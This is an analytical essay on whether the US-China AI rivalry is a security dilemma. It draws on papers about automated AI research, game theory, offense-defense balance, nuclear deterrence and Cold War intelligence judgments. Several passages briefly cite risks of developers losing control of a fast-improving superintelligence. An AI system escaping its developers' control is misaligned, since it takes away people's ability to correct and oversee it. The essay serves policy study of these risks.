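A company can accelerate simply by hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets *r* at 1. The term *c* measures how much the models' capability rises with efficiency, and the paper puts it at 6.5 when it measures capability by the Epoch index. With these values, *e*, the proportional gain in research effort from each extra index point, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

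To estimate *e*, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point. They consider this an overestimate because the fourfold figure is probably too high. By this calculation, the feedback is real but not yet self-sustaining, although they think it is growing stronger.

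In the example, halving the laboratory's training costs brought 4.5 index points, which at 9 percent each, compounded, add about 47 percent to its research effort. But with *r* at 1, the laboratory needs twice the effort to find the next halving in the same time. If the pace of discovery is proportional to effort, the next halving will take about a third longer than the last, unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

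In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider the full automation of AI research. They describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. AI systems would enlarge the research workforce, which would then build better AI systems and grow further. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That would be enough for 20 million expert-level AI researchers if they cost no more to run than today's systems and each used about 500,000 tokens for a day's work. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

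They assume that under full automation, research effort grows in step with software quality. The outcome then depends on a return to research much like *r*, except that it counts only labor. They put this return between 1.2 and 1.9, using earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

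That calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and its main input, the return to research, is uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for that return extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, and Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from the extra chips.

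Experiments need chips too, and a single training run can take three months or more. Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, then even reducing that one's cost to nothing would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI can also improve the remaining part.

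The two papers disagree less than their subjects suggest. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold and, citing Cunningham and colleagues, say that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled does not prove that anyone has crossed the threshold, because the company's other inputs may also have grown.

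A rival has reason to worry well before that point. Feedback that eventually fades can still enlarge a lead, and Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between states. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that states could threaten or take preemptive action if they think a rival may turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

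### Compared with uranium and electricity

Uranium enrichment can also serve peace or war, but it has far fewer uses. In their introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jim Mitre and his fellow editors describe nuclear technology as a narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can observe. A country that doubles its centrifuge output gets more enriched uranium, whose main military use is in bombs. Its neighbors may not know whether it intends to build one, but they know what to fear and which specialists to consult. The extra uranium is no use for breaking into a bank or planning a supply route. It also can't help design a better centrifuge, whereas a better AI model can help build its successor.

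Electricity is closer to AI in its range, since it can power almost anything, but converting to it took decades. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, and electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. Steam-powered factories drove their machines from a central shaft, and owners got the full benefit of electricity only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. A foreign government watching a rival electrify would have had decades to see which industries and weapons resulted.

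AI can spread faster than electricity did because its users already have computers and networks. A laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. A bank or an army will take longer, but neither has to rewire its buildings first. If AI took as long as electricity to put to use, faster research would still serve every purpose, but a rival would have much more time to learn which purposes mattered.

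### Delays outside the laboratory

The most practical objection is that research is only one step toward military power. Armed forces also have to test a weapon, buy it, have it manufactured and train people to use it. AI may do little to shorten those steps, and many leave traces that a rival can see.

Suppose a new missile needs two years of design, two of testing, two of procurement and production, and one of crew training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the program takes 5.2 years instead of seven. A tool for attacking networks might need ten months of development and two of testing. Making its development ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to three. Faster research may therefore serve both purposes at once, but shorten the network tool's schedule by three-quarters and the missile's by about a quarter.

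Chan, Winter and colleagues grant much of this, accepting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Some military uses may never get a realistic test. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such a complex operation beforehand.

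The objection is a strong answer to the fear that faster research will soon produce a new arsenal, but it is weaker when the military product is software, or when a force can load new software onto drones and sensors it already owns.

Delays can also slow the defense. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to recipients one at a time.

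## Whether the US-China AI rivalry is a security dilemma

The AI rivalry between the United States and China is a security dilemma only if both governments would settle for safety and the steps each takes to get it put the other at risk. Alarm at a rival's faster AI research, which could arise whatever the research is for, is not enough. Either condition could fail. One government may want dominance even if it is safe, or a lead in AI may be of little use for attack. It is also possible that only one of the two is racing.

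In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) wrote that both sides in a security dilemma would be preoccupied with defending themselves, regret the conflict and be open to ways of easing it. They would not seize chances to expand unless they thought their security required it. He warned that behavior alone seldom shows whether a rivalry is a security dilemma.

### Three games with the same four numbers

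Suppose each government can either hold back or race. The tables below give the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented and are the same in all three games, which differ only in how the outcomes are ranked.

**Stag hunt (also called the trust or assurance game)**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

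**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

**Deadlock**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, which Jervis uses to model the security dilemma, a government races only because it fears its rival will. With these payoffs, it holds back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Evidence that the rival intends to hold back can therefore be enough to prevent a race.

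In the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence is not enough, because a government that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. But both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so an agreement can work if cheating is risky. Suppose a cheater gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice and 2 if the other side notices in time and races too. If the chance of detection is above one-half, cheating yields less than 3 on average, and each side does better by keeping the agreement. Reassurance in this case has to include a way of catching violations.

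In a deadlock, each side prefers a race to mutual restraint, so reassurance would not change what either does. Even perfect inspections would only confirm that both were racing.

The two governments may have different payoffs. Suppose the United States has stag hunt payoffs but does not know China's. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China also wants only security, and a 90 percent chance that, if so, China would trust it enough to hold back. Multiplying the two gives a 63 percent chance that China holds back, which is below the two-thirds needed for holding back to be the better choice. The United States therefore races, even though it wants only security and thinks China probably does too.

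### Whether superintelligence would make winning worse than restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-developed case for the stag hunt. They argue from premises already accepted by supporters of a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. One premise is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a way around nuclear deterrence. The other premise is that governments are rational, understand these stakes and care most about survival.

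A rival that shares those premises will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack data centers while it still can. Katzke and Futerman think a state could escape this danger only if its rival had not grasped what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it had a good chance of winning. The first condition would remove the reason to race. They consider secrecy unlikely, and a rival that expects a good chance of winning implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

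Even if the race does not lead to war, AI that improves fast enough to overtake every competitor leaves its developers little time to work out how to control it. If they do control it, a small group inside the winning country will hold the same advantage over its own courts, legislature and army that the country holds over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that even the winner would have been better off with mutual restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

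They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but the argument works only if the state that races gets it. On that reading, a government should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that verification could be far from perfect and still permit cooperation.

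The 11 percent depends on two gaps between payoffs. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2 points instead of 10, a loss of 8. A state that holds back while its rival races gets only 1 point less than if it had raced too. Dividing the second gap by the sum of the two gives one-ninth, or about 11 percent. But if superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage, being left without it should be a disaster, and Katzke and Futerman say that a state focused on survival would rate being at a rival's mercy as the worst case. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 11 percent to 93 percent.

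In an example from the same paper, the United States would also need high confidence in China's restraint. It believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance China will. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. By this arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Adding the other dangers of racing lowers this threshold. If racing carried a 40 percent risk of disaster in total, 60 percent confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that informed, cautious governments would be in a stag hunt, but they are less convincing that those governments would find it easy to trust each other.

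Leaders also act on the dangers they believe in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make superintelligence safer, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. A government that accepts this will probably rank winning above mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, objects that the plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government wants to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety.

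Katzke and Futerman accept that nobody can easily separate civilian from military AI, but they make an exception for superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, predicts that such a project would need huge dedicated computing clusters that intelligence agencies could recognize. If so, the rivalry belongs in the cell of Jervis's table where offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look different, so preparations for attack give warning. The exception fits a separate government project better than the programs of late 2026, in which companies automate research on the same kinds of computers that serve their customers. If superintelligence comes out of those programs, the rivalry belongs in the doubly dangerous cell, where offense has the advantage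 and the postures look alike.

### Whether more AI favors the attacker

All of this assumes that superintelligence would give its owner an advantage in attacking. Whether less capable AI favors the attacker may depend on how much of it both sides have. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favors the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough. They suggest that this pattern may help explain the effects of AI that essentially scales up what states can already do.

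A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them separately. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so an attack succeeds if the attackers find at least one that the defenders missed. If each side has a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attackers have about a 10 percent chance of success. If better tools raise both sides' chances of finding each flaw to 50 percent, the attackers succeed 94 percent of the time. But at 99 percent, the attackers' chance of success falls back to about 10 percent, and at 99.9 percent it falls to about 1 percent, because the defenders repair almost every flaw.

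Here the two sides improve together, but if the attackers reach 99 percent while the defenders are still at 50, a break-in is almost certain. Greater investment by both sides may therefore eventually favor the defender, although a lead still helps whichever side has it. In Jervis's terms, as long as offensive and defensive AI look alike, growing investment would move the rivalry through the doubly dangerous situation and into the milder one. Governments cannot determine from Garfinkel and Dafoe's result how far along that path they are.

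States may be worse off when offense has an intermediate advantage than when it has a high one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches this result with a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. At an intermediate advantage, states must arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that do break out are large. At a high advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. However, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, even a short war between them could be the most destructive in history.

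### Submarines, shields and the Strategic Defense Initiative

An AI lead would matter most for nuclear forces. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. Either would threaten the enemy's second strike, its ability to retaliate after being attacked. History suggests that missile defense is no less alarming than the ability to find these weapons, even though interceptors do not destroy cities.

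In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a shield against Soviet missiles. He admitted in the same speech that defenses combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy, and Soviet leaders saw them that way. An imperfect shield is most useful to the side that attacks first, because it then has fewer warheads to stop. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and the shield could stop 80 percent of those fired. If the Soviets fired first, 200 warheads would get through. If the Americans fired first and destroyed 950 warheads on the ground, only ten of the remaining 50 would get through.

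At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile shield program, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The program was for years one of the hardest disputes between the superpowers, although the shield did not exist then and never came into service.

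James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could make either fear come true. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and its rival has many ways to defeat both. The rival can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose the timing and routes of an attack at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, states could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. If missiles could no longer get through, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country. American missile defenses, and the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, already appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defenses cannot stop.

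The attacker also needs everything to work at once. If it has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten. A single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of independence, because one breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine at the same time. Fearon would answer that the attacker could never test the operation in advance, so its leaders would not know whether they had such a breakthrough.

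He extends the argument to conventional war, though he calls this a guess. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. But he says that if only one state could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own, it might gain a great deal in the short run. He adds that even a modest improvement in first-strike forces could set off an arms race or make leaders nervous in a crisis.

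If Fearon is right, defense keeps the advantage, and the rivalry is in the milder of the two situations where offensive and defensive postures look alike. The nuclear part of it might even approach the doubly stable situation, as long as each side can build forces that survive an attack without threatening the other's. Rendall and his co-authors are unpersuaded. They borrow a comparison, saying that people who speculate about how superintelligence might disarm them may be like gorillas wondering how humans would defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of argument that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, policy analysis becomes impossible. He adds that racing would make no sense then either, since nobody could trust their own government with such power.

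Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than who is right. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. Two governments convinced that AI will expose their submarines would behave much as Europe's leaders did in 1914, even if Fearon is right that it won't.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the idea of a race to superintelligence has taken hold in the United States, although no one has yet shown that such a race exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also do not think China's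 public statements and behavior clearly show that it wants to reach superintelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and they compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. That is a good reason to check the claim that China is racing, but it does not refute it, because a company may profit from a real threat.

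Some evidence points the other way. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, publicly described superintelligence as the goal of its AI work. The following month, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States had noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite this report as counterevidence.

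None of this shows that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. A state can compete hard for the industrial benefits of AI without seeking a decisive military advantage, and a company's ambitions are not national strategy. China's public restraint is also weak evidence that it isn't racing, because a government that was racing would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A more cautious conclusion is that China is competing in AI, but its intentions toward superintelligence are unknown.

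American behavior is also mixed. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this to mean that the United States has not consistently been racing either. The sales might still serve a competitive purpose, since another article in AI Frontiers describes them as a bet that selling hardware will win loyalty to American software.

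Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Suppose Chinese leaders have stag hunt payoffs and need at least a two-thirds chance of American restraint to hold back themselves. They put that chance at 70 percent, so they hold back. If the United States then declares a race and their estimate falls to 50 percent, they race too, though their aims have not changed. Americans would then have evidence for their existing belief that China is racing.

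### Greedy states and states that seek dominance to be safe

The whole analysis may give too much weight to fear. Schweller objects that states wanting only security would have little reason to threaten one another, so serious conflict usually means that some state wants more than security. Such a state has deadlock payoffs, and reassurance would only help it.

Each side can find grounds for this suspicion in the other. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so it wants more than it now holds. Fearon's example of how better AI targeting could help a state seize territory is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve robust military superiority and perhaps an "eternal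 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

It is often hard to say whether an aim is greedy, because the answer can depend on how far back one traces the reasons for it. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev seems to have wanted them partly to defend Cuba and the Soviet Union and partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin. The second aim looks offensive, but he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks defensive. A Chinese leader might likewise want AI in order to take Taiwan, and want Taiwan partly because an island armed by the United States seems threatening.

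John Mearsheimer's objection applies even to states that are not greedy. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that great powers can never be certain of each other's present or future intentions, and that the safest course is to become so strong that nobody can threaten them. Such a state does not fit the usual categories of security-seeking and greedy, because it wants only security but will keep competing after its rival stops, in case the rival changes its mind. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that theorists of this school regard signals of peaceful intent as "a doomed hope" because an aggressor has every incentive to fake them.

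Mearsheimer's logic is troubling for AI because a decisive advantage could make the winner of the race safe forever, whereas mutual restraint would keep states safe only until one of them defects. Katzke and Futerman also assume that AI could bring a decisive advantage, but they argue against racing because they think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup. If Fearon is right, no state can gain such an advantage, since a nuclear-armed loser could still destroy the winner's cities. Mearsheimer's argument for racing therefore holds only if AI is powerful enough to cancel nuclear deterrence and still safe enough for its owner to control. A government could believe both, but nobody has been able to test them.

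### The Cold War comparison

In 2001, with some of the Soviet archives available, Jervis asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma. He concluded that it had elements of one but that at root it was at best a clash of social systems. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was. Soviet leaders could not accept that, because they believed history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. The archives show no sign that they seriously planned an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but they did want and expect to gain.

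American Cold War policy was often offensive in effect, though its motive was defensive. Jervis wrote that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". Officials thought competition would last as long as a communist Soviet Union existed, so they tried to weaken the Soviets wherever they could. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma. In an ordinary one, the obstacle is mistrust, which better information can remove. In a deep one, both sides might give up expansion in exchange for safety, but changes in power, technology or events outside their control make safety unattainable. For instance, if each side feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure, even though both want to.

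The AI rivalry has some features of a deep security dilemma. Two countries cannot both be ahead, so an American government that feels safe only with a lead is asking China to accept permanent inferiority. The two countries also have no stable situation to preserve. During the Cold War, revolutions and local wars kept upsetting the balance even when neither superpower had started them. AI companies could have a similar effect, because their discoveries change what both states can do whether or not either government asked for them.

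But Jervis judged some parts of the Cold War differently from the whole. He thought the nuclear arms competition might have been a security dilemma after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could reliably retaliate against an American attack. Each side believed the other wanted superiority for political leverage, but the evidence suggests that "nightmares of inferiority" drove both, reinforced by the influence of their armed forces. The same may have been true of conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviet Union's large army, arranged for attack, frightened the West into expanding its nuclear options. Gorbachev later saw that a defensive posture would have made his own country safer.

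The United States and China may have real conflicts over Taiwan, trade and political values that reassurance would not settle, and still compete in AI research mainly because each fears being second. Whether fear is the main motive is hard to verify because the archives that would show what leaders in Washington and Beijing fear are closed. Jervis noted that historians still disagree about whether a security dilemma caused the First World War, even though the archives from that period are open.

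Jervis argued that the nuclear competition could become safe for both superpowers only once each was willing to stop seeking superiority as long as the other could not achieve it either. In September 2026, Trump still insisted that the United States led China in AI and would continue to lead.

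## What a rival's acceleration reveals about its intentions

American and Chinese leaders cannot read each other's internal records, so they have to infer each other's intentions from actions. A rival might speed up its AI research because it has aggressive aims, but the more likely a peaceful state would be to do the same, the weaker the acceleration is as evidence of aggression.

### Capability and intention

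A state's capability is what it could do, and its intention is what it plans to do. A neighbor with 500 tanks has the capability to invade, whether or not it plans to. Military planners traditionally judge by capability because tanks take years to build, while a government can change its plans in a week or be replaced by one with different plans.

A rival's weapons are easier to observe than its plans. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes George Tenet, a former head of American intelligence, who recalled that from the mid-1960s the United States knew roughly how many warheads and combat aircraft the Soviets had, but not what they meant to do with them. Intelligence, he said, was always better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

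Some theorists have turned this habit into a principle. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* describes a dispute among realists, who see power as central to relations between states. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, concludes that states must assume the worst because they cannot be certain of each other's motives. Defensive realists reply that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture.

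A general deciding how many troops should guard a border can reasonably assume the worst, because he has to prepare for whatever could cross it. But this assumption is not an estimate of what the neighbor wants, and a government that uses it as one treats a danger as likely just because it is possible.

### What Bayes' rule permits

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let D mean that the rival seeks dominance, S that it seeks only security, and A that it accelerates its AI research. The probability that an accelerating rival seeks dominance is then:

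P(D | A) = P(A | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(A | D) × P(D) + P(A | S) × P(S)]

Suppose an observer believes there is a 30 percent chance that its rival seeks dominance rather than security. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would seek dominance and 700 would seek security. If all 300 dominance-seekers accelerate, and 95 percent of the security-seekers, or 665, do too, then 300 of the 965 accelerating rivals, or about 31 percent, seek dominance. Seeing its rival accelerate should therefore raise the observer's estimate by only about one percentage point.

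The result changes if security-seekers usually hold back. If only 20 percent of them accelerate, the observer's rival is one of 440 accelerating states, and 300 of those, or 68 percent, are dominance-seekers.

| Share of security-seekers that accelerate | Belief that an accelerating rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 31% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 68% |

For AI research, the upper rows seem more plausible. Faster research can bring in revenue, improve defenses and keep a country from falling behind, and companies pursue it without government orders. A security-seeking state would have to give up these benefits to look different from an aggressor. Glaser, drawing on Kydd, argues that a buildup does suggest greed if the observer thinks the rival already felt secure. This is a good argument for the lower rows when the buildup consists of tanks, for which a secure state has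 little use, but it is weaker for AI because a secure state still wants the revenue.

Restraint would be far more informative than acceleration. Suppose dominance-seekers accelerate 99 percent of the time instead of always. Then three of the 300 hold back, along with 35 of the 700 security-seekers, so a state that holds back has only an 8 percent chance of being a dominance-seeker. But few states of either kind would hold back, and the 8 percent figure applies only if those that did could have accelerated.

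Repeated reports can also mislead. If an analyst using the 95 percent figure treats ten reports of faster research as independent evidence, his belief will rise from 30 percent to 42 percent. If all ten describe one program responding to one market, it should rise only to 31 percent.

A state's uncertainty about what a rival's AI program is for is not a reason to think the program is hostile. The program could be for attack, but concluding that it probably is requires a further premise.

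### The missing premise

One possible reason to confront a rival is that the potential loss is so large that even a small probability calls for action. Suppose that mistakenly confronting a security-seeking rival causes a loss of 5, in wasted money and worse relations, and that failing to confront a dominance-seeking one causes a loss of 10. If confrontation prevents the second loss, it is the better choice only when the probability of dominance-seeking is above one-third, so a government should wait whether it puts that probability at 30 percent or 31.

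Now suppose the rival's faster research lets it do twice as much damage, so the loss is 20. The threshold falls to 20 percent, and the same government should act. The government has learned almost nothing about the rival's intentions, but the rival is now more dangerous if those intentions are bad. This is the best argument for judging by capability.

However, if the loss was 100 all along, the threshold was below 5 percent, and the government should have acted before it saw any acceleration. The harm from a mistaken response matters just as much. If the response is an attack on the data centers of a nuclear power, the harm from a mistake might also be 100, and the government would then need to be more than 50 percent sure even to prevent a loss of 100. A large possible loss can justify precautions that do little harm if the rival turns out to be peaceful, but it is much harder to justify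 an attack this way.

Another possible explanation is that the observer was already suspicious. If a government is 80 percent sure that its rival seeks dominance, seeing the rival accelerate raises its confidence only to 81 percent. Its conclusion may be right, but nearly all the support comes from whatever persuaded it beforehand, and it should defend that evidence instead of citing the acceleration.

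This prior information is central to Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), which holds that a state should choose its strategy based on its own motives, its material situation and what it knows about its adversary's motives. He illustrated the last factor in GW Research (2011) with the example that the United States worries more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's long-established nuclear arsenal, because it is confident that Britain wants only security. Cold War hawks and doves similarly disagreed about Soviet motives. Hawks thought the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order, while doves thought it was largely reacting to American threats, and each group's preferred policy followed from its belief.

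Glaser expected the same argument to develop over China, and he advised both China and, especially, the United States not to infer too much from each other's actions. He was optimistic partly because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons gave each country a large defensive advantage. In the arithmetic above, such an advantage reduces the loss from misjudging a hostile rival, so a government can more safely wait for better evidence. He wrote long before anyone had automated much AI research, and his reasoning holds only if AI leaves that advantage intact.

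The two types in the calculation are also a simplification, because a state may be both greedy and insecure. Offensive forces that a state does not need for its security do not prove greed either. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, pointed out that a state may build them to trade away in arms control talks or because of its domestic politics. Proof that a rival's AI program exceeded its security needs would therefore make hostile aims more likely but would not prove them.

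The remaining candidate is biased inference. In the spiral model, an official who is certain that his own country threatens nobody sees no reason for a peaceful rival to speed up. He may therefore estimate that only 20 percent of security-seekers accelerate, when the true figure is 95 percent. His belief that the rival is aggressive then jumps to 68 percent, even though his arithmetic is correct. According to Yarhi-Milo, the sign of bias is that people with the same starting belief and the same uncertainty draw different lessons from the same evidence. Disagreement alone does not prove bias, because reasonable people can start from different beliefs.

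### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the second Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

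She tested three explanations. The first was that observers judge a rival's intentions by its military capabilities. The second was that they judge by costly actions, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, her own theory of "selective attention", was that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence services rely on the subject they know best, usually weapons.

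The Soviet buildup of the late 1970s worried American defense officials, but when Carter and his two main foreign policy advisers explained their views of Soviet intentions, they cited Soviet conduct rather than the buildup. In February 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent Carter a table that classified Soviet behavior as benign, neutral or malignant and did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski saw the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw it as an attempt to exploit an opportunity.

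The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 persuaded Carter that Brzezinski was right. Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that June and thought they had reached an understanding, so he felt personally betrayed. Vance called the invasion an aberration and did not change his mind. The intelligence agencies also disagreed with one another, but they based their judgments on Soviet military strength. Those that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected a more aggressive foreign policy.

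The gap between leaders and agencies was widest at the end of the Cold War. By mid-1988 Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz had decided that Soviet aims had changed. They pointed to the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's political reforms and their own meetings with Soviet leaders. American defense officials still believed that Soviet military power was growing, and the intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until 1987, never revised his view, and did not think that even the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviets had given up their long-term designs.

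Judging a rival by its capabilities does not always produce alarm. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and throughout the decade they assumed that Germany was unlikely to risk war until it was ready. Personal impressions were no more reliable. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

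Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those capabilities as evidence of Soviet intentions. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI. One who assumes that China wants superintelligence may count every large Chinese data center as part of a superintelligence program, then cite the program's size as proof that China wants superintelligence.

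Yarhi-Milo's findings count against the idea that governments automatically read a stronger rival as a hostile one. Civilian leaders did not treat military capabilities as their main evidence of intentions in any of her three cases. But three cases are few, and all concern Western democracies judging dictatorships. The British military chiefs also left political intelligence to the Foreign Office, which may partly explain why they concentrated on weapons. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. If the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence service may give great weight to a report that a rival's research has accelerated, while a president goes by his last meeting with the rival's leader.

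### How the Space Shuttle became a bomber

During the anti-satellite talks, Soviet negotiators treated the American shuttle as a possible weapon. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020) reconstructs a 1976 study in which two able Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, reached that conclusion from mostly public information.

The mathematicians began with an American government report that they read as naming the Pentagon as the shuttle's main future user. This was a mistranslation, since the original called the Pentagon only an important user. Then they considered the cost. NASA, the American civilian space agency, was promising cheaper launches. But the orbiter made up about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so an expendable rocket of similar size could carry a payload about three times as heavy. The mathematicians saw no advantage in the shuttle during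 launch or in orbit, so they looked for one during the return.

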